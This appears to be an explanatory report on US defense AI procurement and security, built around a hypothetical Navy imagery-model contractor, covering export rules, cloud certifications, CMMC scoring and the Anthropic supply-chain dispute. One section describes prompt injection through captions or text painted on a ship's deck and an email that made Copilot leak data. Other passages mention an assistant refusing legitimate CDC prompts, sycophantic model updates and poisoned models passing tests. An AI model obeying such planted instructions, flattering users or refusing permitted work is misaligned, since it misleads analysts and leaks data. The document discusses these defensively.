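On July 1, 2014, the government moved some military training equipment from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The law firm Miller Canfield explains that the treatment of simulation software depends on its performance, the technical data it uses and the item it simulates. A simulator with no data loaded might therefore fall under Commerce, while State controls the drone data that Pellworth loads into it.

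Technical support is an easy way to break these rules. Richardson notes in *The Real Export Compliance Challenges of Simulation* that a vendor often has to configure a customer's controlled data before the software can process it. If the vendor's engineer is a foreign national, access to that data may count as an export, and the support may become a defense service that needs a license. Pellworth should prepare invented data that reproduces the fault and use it for support calls.

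A release agreement can be stricter than the export rules. BRAWLER is for domestic use, and its release agreement grants no export license. A recipient needs written government approval before using BRAWLER in a contract with a foreign government.

### What leaves the simulator

| Output | What it could reveal | Safer course |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images and sensor data | The ship, sensor or threat models behind them | Generate them from unclassified models |
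| Logs and replays | Positions, detections and shots throughout a run | Keep them inside |
| Scores | The conditions of the test | Fix the conditions in advance, or release one overall result |
| Trained policy | The limits it learned to respect | Keep it inside unless the owners of the threat data approve |

Pellworth needs to bring out only the scores from its tests of the imagery model, but even the scores could reveal the reach of the defenses. If the drone survives only beyond 70 kilometers, for example, a sheet that listed the model's accuracy only at 70, 80 and 90 kilometers would reveal that limit. Pellworth and the Navy should choose a full range of distances before the test, such as every ten kilometers from 10 to 100, and report the results for all of them. They can include the closer distances because the simulator can render ships even where no drone would survive.

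Repeated tests also leak information, but more slowly. Each pass or fail result reveals at most one bit, yet nine results were enough to find the edge of the radar's range. Someone who controlled both the model and the test settings could do this deliberately. The Navy should control the settings itself and limit how many results leave the system.

Pellworth will be tempted to use synthetic images because real pictures of some ships are scarce. If it fine-tunes on images from the classified simulator, it will need to treat the new adapter as cautiously as one trained on classified photographs. Pellworth could avoid this problem by rendering ships from public plans in a simulator that doesn't contain the threat models.

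### Can a trained policy reveal the threat models?

The Navy might next ask Pellworth for a policy that steers the drone. In the simulator, the policy would receive rewards for photographing ships and a penalty each time it lost the drone. It would contain no table of missile ranges, but it could hardly perform well without learning to keep the drone outside them.

A thief could run the policy in a homemade simulator that contained no secrets. The thief could place a radar at different distances, watch where the drone turned away, and use the same halving method to estimate the limit the policy had learned. If the policy's inputs identify the type of radar, the thief could do this for each type. A policy trained on one real coast might also avoid an apparently empty stretch of water, which would suggest that the United States knew about a hidden missile battery there.

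The estimate wouldn't be exact, because where the drone turns also depends on its speed, its fuel and how heavily the training penalized losing the drone. Pellworth could make the estimate even less exact by varying the missile's range at random between training runs, perhaps from 30 to 90 kilometers. The policy would then learn to handle the whole span instead of the true figure, though it would probably keep the drone farther away than necessary and bring back worse pictures. There is no accepted test for how much can be inferred from a policy, so these measures reduce the risk by an unknown amount.

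No published rule specifically covers releasing such a policy, so Pellworth should treat it like an adapter and start from the highest classification of anything used in training. The Navy may not be able to lower that classification alone, because the intelligence agencies that produced the threat models have authority over their own information. For example, a policy trained against threat models from three agencies could need approval from each of them.

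The simulator's release agreement may also apply. The BRAWLER terms require anyone who passes "data derived from use" of the program to a third party to attach the agreement's conditions. A trained policy fits that wording, although the drafters were probably thinking of tables of results.

A classified policy is also awkward to use, because it has to fly on a drone that might come down in hostile territory. Pellworth should therefore train the policy on invented threats first and use the classified simulator only to test it. If the scores are good enough, the policy can stay unclassified as long as nothing else in it is sensitive. If they aren't, the Navy has to decide whether the better flying it could get by training on the classified simulator is worth the risk of losing a classified policy in hostile territory.

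### The synthetic training environment in the FY2027 defense bill

Section 224 of the FY2027 defense bill, which Congress has not enacted, concerns a "synthetic training environment" for operations in the Indo-Pacific. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on December 8, 2026, after the House passed its version on July 22.

The provision grew out of a plan to train people, though its name could suggest synthetic data for training AI. It has the same heading as Section 220 of the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 220 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to establish an environment combining real forces, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, where US and allied forces would train together and rehearse operational plans. It did not mention AI, though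 its call for "experimentation for emerging capabilities" could include it, and it put no security duties on companies that train models.

Much of this already exists. The Indo-Pacific Command has built up a program for linked training and rehearsal since 2022 (U.S. Pacific Command, *Transforming the Theater*, 2026). In June 2026, live pilots, simulators and computer-generated forces took part in the same exercise (U.S. Pacific Command, *Valiant Shield 26 Breaks New Ground in Vast Synthetic Training Environment*, 2026).

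Allied access would probably be the hardest part to secure. The June text required it, "consistent with applicable law and security requirements", and added no standard of its own. ASDNews' *HII Partners with USAF and RAAF* (2025) reports that American and Australian crews have already trained together in simulated F-35s, so sharing is possible. But the Pentagon can't put a threat model closed to foreign nationals into a shared environment. It would need a version that allies may see. If that version were less accurate, the scores Pellworth's model got against it would be less useful to the Navy.

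## Running a model for the government as a cloud service

Once the Navy accepts the imagery model, Pellworth runs it in a commercial cloud, where three parties share the security work. The cloud host owns the buildings, accelerators and networks. Pellworth developed the adapted model and operates the service. The Navy controls the analysts' accounts and decides what they may use the service for. The company that trained the underlying commercial model is not involved in daily operation, because Pellworth holds its own copy of the weights.

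### One request from login to answer

A Navy analyst signs in with a smart card. The Navy's login system sends a signed statement of who the analyst is and which pictures they may see to Pellworth's gateway, the only entrance to the service. The gateway checks the signature and the analyst's daily limit, then accepts a picture of a patrol ship and a question about where else the ship has appeared.

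A search program finds similar pictures among those the analyst is allowed to see, and the service combines them with the question into one prompt. The model server already has the weights and the adapter in memory. It generates the answer one token at a time and stores intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for each token. If the answer requires the distance between two harbors, the model outputs a request for a tool, an ordinary program such as a map lookup. Separate software determines whether to run the tool. The service then marks the answer, logs the exchange and replies to the analyst.

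| Step | Cloud host secures | Pellworth secures | Navy secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Its own administrators' accounts | The check on each signed statement | Smart cards, analysts' computers, removal of people who leave |
| Gateway | Network links, defense against floods of traffic | Permissions and usage limits | The list of approved users |
| Search | Storage hardware and disk encryption | The filter that hides pictures an analyst may not see | Correct markings on the pictures |
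| Model server | Accelerators and separation between customers | Verified weights, a fixed version, memory cleared between users | Approval of each version |
| Tools | Isolated machines to run them on | Narrow permissions for each tool | The list of actions that need a person's approval |
| Logs | Records of its own staff's actions | Records of requests, without the pictures | Review, and the retention period |
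| Answer | The encrypted connection | The marking | The analyst's check against the original pictures |

Mistakes are most likely where two parties each think the other is responsible. Even when the host encrypts every disk, strangers can download the Navy's pictures if Pellworth leaves a storage folder open to the internet. Large hosts publish a document that divides the duties between them and their customers. Pellworth should fill in its own column and attach the document to the Navy contract.

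### FedRAMP and its faster route

Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an assessor examines a cloud service once, and any agency can reuse the evidence instead of starting from scratch. Each agency still decides for itself whether to accept the risk. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program now calls a "FedRAMP authorization" a certification because far too many people believed the old term meant acceptance across the whole government. The host's certification covers the host's part of the work, and a Navy official still has to issue an authorization to operate for the whole service.

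FedRAMP has also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes A through D. Class A is for pilots, Class B is equivalent to Low, Class C is equivalent to Moderate, and Class D replaces High.

Companies can currently get a certification in two ways. The older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. It relies on long written security plans and has usually required an agency to sponsor the company. The newer route, 20x, relies on measurable results that the company's systems can check automatically and keep reporting. It also needs no sponsor, which GSA (2025) presented as a way to get AI services to agencies sooner.

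FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to all providers, with Class B and Class C applications starting on August 31, 2026. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on November 2. In October, the program was still asking for comments on requirements for a Class D pilot, so a company that wants Class D, the highest class, needs Rev5 today.

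**Priority for AI services.** In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to some AI services. Under FedRAMP (2025), a qualifying service must offer a conversational AI engine for everyday use by federal workers, with single sign-on and role-based access. It must also have demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers. The provider must guarantee that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.

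OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization for it by early November 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer API (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement came almost eight months after FedRAMP listed ChatGPT Enterprise, even though the service had priority. Pellworth's imagery model wouldn't get priority, since few agencies outside defense need to detect warships.

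FedRAMP certification shows much more about the cloud than about the model. The AI criteria don't test whether the model obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document, or whether its answers are right. FedRAMP has also removed most of the values it used to set within the SP 800-53 controls and expects providers to choose their own, so two services in the same class may differ more than before. The Navy will have to read each service's certification package as well as check its class.

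### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Pentagon adds its own requirements, which vary by impact level. (Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because they were merged into neighboring levels.) The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) reviews each cloud service and grants it a provisional authorization at one of these levels. Under the DFARS, a contracting officer can normally buy cloud services only from a provider with a provisional authorization at the appropriate level.

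| Level | Permitted data | Separation | Location | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and less sensitive non-public information, but no CUI | Software separates customers in a shared commercial cloud | US territory or Pentagon premises, unless an official allows otherwise | Basic background check |
| 4 | CUI | Stronger software separation in a shared cloud | Same | US persons with a background investigation suited to their access |
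| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Normally hardware that only federal customers share | Same | Same as level 4 |
| 6 | Information classified up to secret | Hardware dedicated to classified work, on a secret network | Same, in facilities approved for classified work | US citizens with a secret clearance |

"US persons" includes permanent residents as well as citizens. The requirements in the staff column became a public issue in 2025, when it emerged that Microsoft had engineers in China helping maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to judge what the commands would do. The Pentagon ended the arrangement.

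Pellworth's drone images are CUI, so the service needs at least level 4. It would need level 5 if the Navy decides that interpreting the images makes the service a national security system, and a version that handled secret photographs would need level 6. Moving up a level after launch requires different hardware and perhaps different support staff. If the Navy buys the service as a ready-made cloud product, instead of commissioning a Navy system that runs in a cloud, Pellworth may need its own provisional authorization in addition to the host's.

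### Which models have approval

DISA and FedRAMP approve services, not models. The same model can have level 5 approval in one company's government cloud and no approval on its developer's public website, so whether a model is approved for government use depends on the service that runs it.

| Service | Approval | Date | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | FedRAMP High, levels 4 and 5 | June 2025 | The Pentagon ordered its removal in March 2026 |
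| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's developer interface | FedRAMP 20x Moderate | April 2026 | OpenAI's announcement mentions no impact level |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's government clouds | FedRAMP High, levels 4, 5 and 6 | 2024 to 2025 | Microsoft runs the service |
| Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform | Level 5 | December 2025 | The first model on the platform |

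The Claude entry comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes those approvals as the highest available for unclassified information. OpenAI's Moderate authorization must have come through the 20x pilot, because FedRAMP granted no full Class C certification until the autumn. FedRAMP has marked pilot certifications separately in its public listing since October.

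A customer also can't tell much from an approval about which version it will get. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its FedRAMP environment in April, and said it still had work to do to close the gap with its commercial products. An agency that has read a review of a company's newest model should ask whether the government service offers that model.

### Two cloud rules that people confuse

Under this contract, Pellworth runs a cloud AI imagery service for Navy analysts, and its own engineers want a cloud AI coding assistant that can read captions while they debug the training software. A different DFARS rule applies to each service, and the same picture can pass through both.

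DFARS 252.239-7010 covers the imagery service because the Navy is buying a cloud service from Pellworth. The clause requires Pellworth to apply the safeguards for the impact level that the Navy chose. Government data must stay in US territory or on Pentagon premises unless the contracting officer allows otherwise. Pellworth may open, use or disclose the data only as the contract permits. Without written approval, it may use information about the service's operation only to run the environment that holds the data. If it receives a subpoena or warrant for the data, it must promptly tell the contracting officer.

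The coding assistant is covered by a paragraph in DFARS 252.204-7012, the CUI clause, that applies when a contractor uses an outside cloud provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information for its own work. Pellworth must make sure the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. The provider must also comply with the clause's terms on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving the Pentagon access for an investigation. The paragraph doesn't mention impact levels or require the data to stay in the United States.

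A FedRAMP Moderate service could therefore be acceptable for Pellworth's engineers but not for Navy analysts, even when both are asking about the same caption. Salespeople who describe a product as "approved for government" rarely say which of these customers they mean.

**Why an ordinary chatbot account fails.** An engineer who pastes captions into a public chatbot usually breaks this rule as well as causing a spill. The provider's consumer service almost certainly has no FedRAMP certification. A provider without one can still count as equivalent, but a Pentagon memorandum of December 2023 requires a FedRAMP-recognized assessor to find that the service meets every control in the Moderate baseline. Few companies would pay for that assessment without also getting certified. The provider's standard terms also won't include a commitment to preserve disk images for Pentagon investigators, and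 a consumer plan may let the provider train on the captions.

A paid business plan may not be in the certified environment, even if the vendor's government service is certified. Pellworth has to check the exact product, the address its staff log in to, and which features the certification covers. A plug-in that sends text to another company may well fall outside the certification.

Under its new rules, FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive, and it expects validated FIPS 140 encryption only for sensitive data. Providers have to document where they use it. The duty to use validated encryption for CUI still applies to Pellworth's captions, but a Class C label alone won't show whether a given feature provides it. The Pentagon's clause still names the Moderate baseline, not Class C or 20x. FedRAMP's mapping suggests that a Class C service qualifies, but Pellworth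 should get the contracting officer's agreement in writing before it relies on a 20x certification.

Pellworth could avoid the paragraph's requirements by running an open-weight coding model on its training cluster, where SP 800-171 already applies. The model might be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it would probably be good enough to debug a script that loads pictures.

### What can go wrong while the model answers

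Inference services share expensive hardware among customers, which sometimes exposes one customer's data to another. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's caching software showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Shared caches can also leak information more subtly. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so providers save the intermediate results for a common opening and reuse them. If customers share these saved results, an outsider can send a guessed opening and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text. At level 5, the Navy would normally share hardware only with other federal customers, but Pellworth should still keep the Navy's saved results separate.

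Prompts can also survive in logs and backups, and a court may override a provider's promise to delete them. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and the order remained in effect for months. The surest protection is to configure the model server never to write prompts to disk and to keep the only log on a system the Navy controls.

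**Review for abuse.** Commercial providers scan prompts for signs of crime or weapons work, and staff may read the prompts that are flagged. A Navy analyst's ordinary questions about missiles and targets would trigger the scanner repeatedly. Under DFARS 252.239-7010, Pellworth's staff couldn't read the flagged prompts unless the contract authorized it, and GSA's clause for language models also limits human access.

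Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security users, shows one way around this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block or change an answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Pellworth could likewise send its alerts to Navy security staff. The Navy would still catch an employee who misused the service, but the developer would learn nothing from the attempt.

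**Hostile instructions.** A language model receives the analyst's question and the retrieved text as one stream and cannot reliably tell instructions from quoted text, a weakness nobody has fixed. If the search index includes captions from a public ship-spotting website, a foreign navy could post a photograph there with a caption telling any AI system to describe the vessel as a trawler. It could also paint the instruction on a deck. In 2025 researchers found that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed that particular flaw.

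The practical defense is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong text, and to limit what can happen as a result. Pellworth should enforce permissions in the gateway and the tools, where the model's output can't change them. Each tool should run with the analyst's own permissions, never broader ones. The service doesn't need a route to the open internet, and without one, a misled model couldn't send the pictures there. SP 800-53 covers such limits under AC-4, its control on information flow. These measures don't prevent false answers, so the service should also show the analyst the pictures behind each answer.

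**Copying through queries.** A user can imitate the model without stealing its weights by sending it thousands of pictures and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, also has a legitimate use: developers make small models from large ones with it. The copy is usually worse than the original, but making it costs far less than doing the original research.

Usage limits slow this down. If a useful copy took 100,000 answers, a stolen account asking ten questions a minute would collect them in a week:

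100,000 ÷ (10 × 60 × 24) ≈ 6.9 days

With a limit of 500 questions a day, copying the model would take 200 days, and an account that used its full allowance every day would look odd long before then. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, but getting them is much harder on a service that requires a Navy smart card than on a public website. Pellworth should also return only text and withhold the model's probabilities for each word, which make copying more efficient. It cannot stop people from copying the underlying commercial model, which anyone can query through the supplier's own service. The supplier may get help from the partnerships between agencies and companies in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026. These can include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and staff vetting.

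**Unannounced updates.** Providers of commercial AI services often change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. A similarly small change could alter how often an imagery model mistakes a frigate for a freighter, and analysts might not notice for weeks. An update to the commercial model would also break Pellworth's adapter.

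Since Pellworth holds the weights, it can choose which version to run and when to replace it. Before each replacement, it should test both versions on the images the Navy withheld from training, get the Navy's approval, and keep the old version ready in case the new one performs poorly. A customer who rents a model from its developer has less control. OpenAI adds features to its FedRAMP environment through a process for notifying agencies of significant changes, so the customer should ask whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

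### Who can switch the system off

Federal policy now requires more than notice of updates. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end the contracts and subcontract work of companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

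The demand concerns what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. Taken literally, that is very hard to meet in a commercial cloud, where the host can always cut the power. A contract can forbid the host to do so, but can't remove the ability. How close a system comes depends mainly on where the weights are:

- If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off access, change the model and possibly read the prompts.
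- If the developer hands the weights to a separate cloud company, the developer loses those powers and the cloud company can still stop the service.
- If the government runs the weights on its own machines, neither company can reach them, and the government has to do all the maintenance.

Pellworth's service is of the middle kind, and Pellworth is another company that could stop it. The Navy could require a second copy of the whole service with another host, its own keys, and software with no license check that could lock it out. The contract should also cover emergencies. If an intruder gets into the model server at 3 a.m., Pellworth needs to isolate the server at once, but a strict reading of the memorandum would make Pellworth wait for approval. The Navy can approve that action in advance.

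Developers want to keep some control for several reasons. They know their models' failures better than the customer does, and may find a dangerous one after delivery. Monitoring helps them catch spies and criminals who use stolen accounts. Some also believe the technology can't safely handle certain uses. According to the court, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address.

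The military responds that a vendor doesn't command troops. A model that refuses a request during an operation could lead to deaths, and the officer responsible can't negotiate with a company at that moment. Safeguards designed for the public do interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reason to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic had to help arrange suitable access.

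Some of this disagreement has a technical solution. Monitoring can run inside the government's environment, as it does with Claude Gov, and the developer can report a flaw and supply a corrected model for the government to test. Neither requires a remote switch. But engineering can't settle who decides which uses are acceptable. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, argues that this authority belongs with Congress. In a separate assessment in the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the memorandum's language suggests, but asks how the country benefits from losing one of the leading AI companies.

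### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the first real test of how far the government can go against a vendor that insists on limits on how its model is used. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 and had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

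In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, and it gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

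Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The question made Michael worry that the company might stop its software from working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

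**Anthropic's case.** Anthropic answered that it couldn't do what Michael feared, because once it delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and a new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon and the cloud providers have tested it. The two limits were contract terms, which Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors.

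Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon used two statutes. One of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, the federal district court in Northern California ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. It found that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's public criticism. The court held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

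The judge also noted that Michael wrote to Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement, and that the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. But the judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic didn't dispute that, so the case concerned only the penalty.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under this law. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that the lack of a remote switch didn't matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. It also found that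 Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, she read manipulation as requiring similar deception. On that reading, a company that openly enforces its contract terms would not be engaging in manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

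The majority's concern about future versions is reasonable. Testing each one wouldn't fully protect a customer that distrusted the developer, because a model with hidden behavior like that in the poisoning experiments can pass ordinary tests. But every developer trains new versions, and the majority's reasoning doesn't require that Anthropic tampered with anything. Under that reasoning, the Pentagon could threaten any AI supplier with the same label during a disagreement over terms. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking the label.

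For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

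Pellworth could lose its commercial model in the same way if the Pentagon had a dispute with the supplier. It should read the supplier's usage terms before it bids, because Hegseth's January memo requires "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts and Pellworth can't grant the Navy rights it doesn't have. It should also fine-tune and test an adapter for a second commercial model, so that a designation would interrupt the Navy's service for days rather than months.

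## How compliance is checked, incidents reported and failures punished

The Navy mostly has to take Pellworth's word for the security of its training cluster and model repository. Pellworth describes its own security, grades it, and has an executive vouch for the grade. The Pentagon planned to have outside assessors check many such grades from November 2026, then suspended the plan in July.

### From the security plan to an assessment

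Pellworth starts by writing a system security plan, which defines the system boundary and describes how the company meets each of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 within that boundary. A company without a plan can't get a score, because an assessor would have nothing to compare the system with.

The company then assesses itself. NIST divides the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and a company meets a requirement only if it meets every objective under it. The requirement to limit access to authorized users, for example, also covers programs that act for those users, so Pellworth could fail it by letting a coding agent work under an engineer's login.

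Pellworth enters its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a Pentagon database that contracting officers check before they award a contract. A senior official at the company then affirms in the same database that Pellworth meets the requirements and will keep meeting them. The official must repeat the affirmation every year, or the Department of War treats the assessment as lapsed. The affirmation is an executive's statement to the government, and the Justice Department can use it in court.

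CMMC makes these steps a condition of winning a contract. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the program's three levels.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Original plan | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 in the FAR clause | Self-assessment every year | Same |
| 2 | CUI | 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | Outside assessment for many contracts, self-assessment for the rest, every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
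| 3 | CUI in high-priority programs | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessment | None |

The outside assessors work for private firms accredited by The Cyber AB, a nonprofit. They examine policies and technical records, interview staff and test selected security measures. Government assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency still check some companies during the suspension, and their result replaces the company's own result if the two differ.

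Pellworth and its labeling firm both need Level 2, because both hold CUI. Pellworth can't look up the firm's score in the database, so it has to ask the firm. It should also avoid asking other suppliers for a higher level than their work requires. CSIS reports that prime contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't involve CUI, in case it does later. The studio that built the harbor simulator from public charts should need only Level 1.

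### Why 95 points can be a failing score

A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it doesn't meet. Forty-four requirements are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. The security plan is also required but has no point value. The lowest possible score is therefore −203.

| Gap | Points lost | Can Pellworth fix it after award? |
|---|---|---|
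| The cluster runs programs that nobody approved | 5 | No |
| Engineers have broader permissions than they need | 3 | No |
| Nobody scans files from outside | 3 | No |
| Checkpoints sit unencrypted on temporary storage | 1 | Yes |
| Backups of the images lack protection | 1 | Yes |
| Accelerators keep data in memory between jobs | 1 | Yes |
| One engineer can both approve and release a model | 1 | Yes |

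110 − 5 − (2 × 3) − (4 × 1) = 95

According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a company needs 88 points for "conditional" Level 2 status, which lets it win the contract and close its remaining gaps within 180 days. Pellworth scores 95 but still fails because some requirements can't be deferred. A company may defer only one-point requirements, except that it may also defer the three-point deduction for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. Five of the one-point requirements can't be deferred either, including those on escorting visitors and logging physical access.

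Pellworth therefore has to fix the top three gaps before it can claim any status. Doing so would raise its score to 106, and it would then have up to 180 days to close the other four. A company with a single five-point gap would fail despite scoring 105, even though another could qualify at 88 with 22 deferrable one-point gaps.

The rule makes sense for an office network, where failing to meet the five-point requirements gives an intruder the easiest way in, but it suits a training cluster less well. Pellworth could spend six months with unencrypted checkpoints and uncleared accelerators and still hold a valid status. Signing model files and tracing training data don't affect the score, so a company with a perfect 110 could be training on poisoned captions.

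### What the Pentagon suspended

Phase I of CMMC, which relies on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended all later phases. Phase II would have introduced outside assessments in November 2026, Phase III would have added Level 3 in November 2027, and Phase IV would have extended the program to all covered contracts in November 2028.

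Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers must remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable". For existing contracts, they have until the next option or scheduled administrative change to do so. Holland & Knight (2026) read the suspension more narrowly, as still letting the Pentagon choose to require an outside assessment under Phase I. That reading seems to conflict with the Department of War's page, which says the paused program "may only require self-assessments". If Pellworth finds an outside assessment requirement in a new solicitation, it should ask whether it was left in by mistake.

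The duties themselves haven't changed. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) lists DFARS 252.204-7012, Revision 2 of SP 800-171, posted scores and incident reports as mandatory and enforceable. Outside assessors are still working, so Pellworth could voluntarily pay for an assessment to catch its mistakes.

The suspension may not last in its present form. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers et al., 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking. The firm has a financial interest, but its argument isn't frivolous, because the four phases are part of a codified regulation, 32 CFR Part 170, and agencies normally have to invite public comment before they change one. If the firm wins, Phase II could be reinstated after its original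 start date has passed, when few contractors would be ready.

### Is the saving worth it?

*DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes Davies as writing that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense supplier base quickly. The costs are high for a small company. According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimates that a first outside assessment at Level 2 costs about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 goes to the assessor and most of the rest is the company's own time. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000.

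There were also too few assessors. *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*, from the trade association ACRA, cites more than 100,000 companies that needed an assessment and about 100 organizations accredited to do them. Since a certificate lasts three years, each organization would have had to finish more than one assessment every working day, so some delay was probably unavoidable. GAO, Congress's auditing office, had warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage and that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

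The assessor's fee is only about 5% of the $594,000, though the two estimates come from different agencies and may not describe the same kind of company. The larger expenses are for secure systems, software and staff, and contractors that hold CUI have had to meet the standard since 2017. A company that finds the full amount prohibitive has probably not been doing what its contracts require. Suspending the assessment would save it those larger expenses only if it kept breaking the rules.

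There is good reason to think some companies will violate the standard. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten were violating it. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) notes that self-assessments are not the same as independent checks. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

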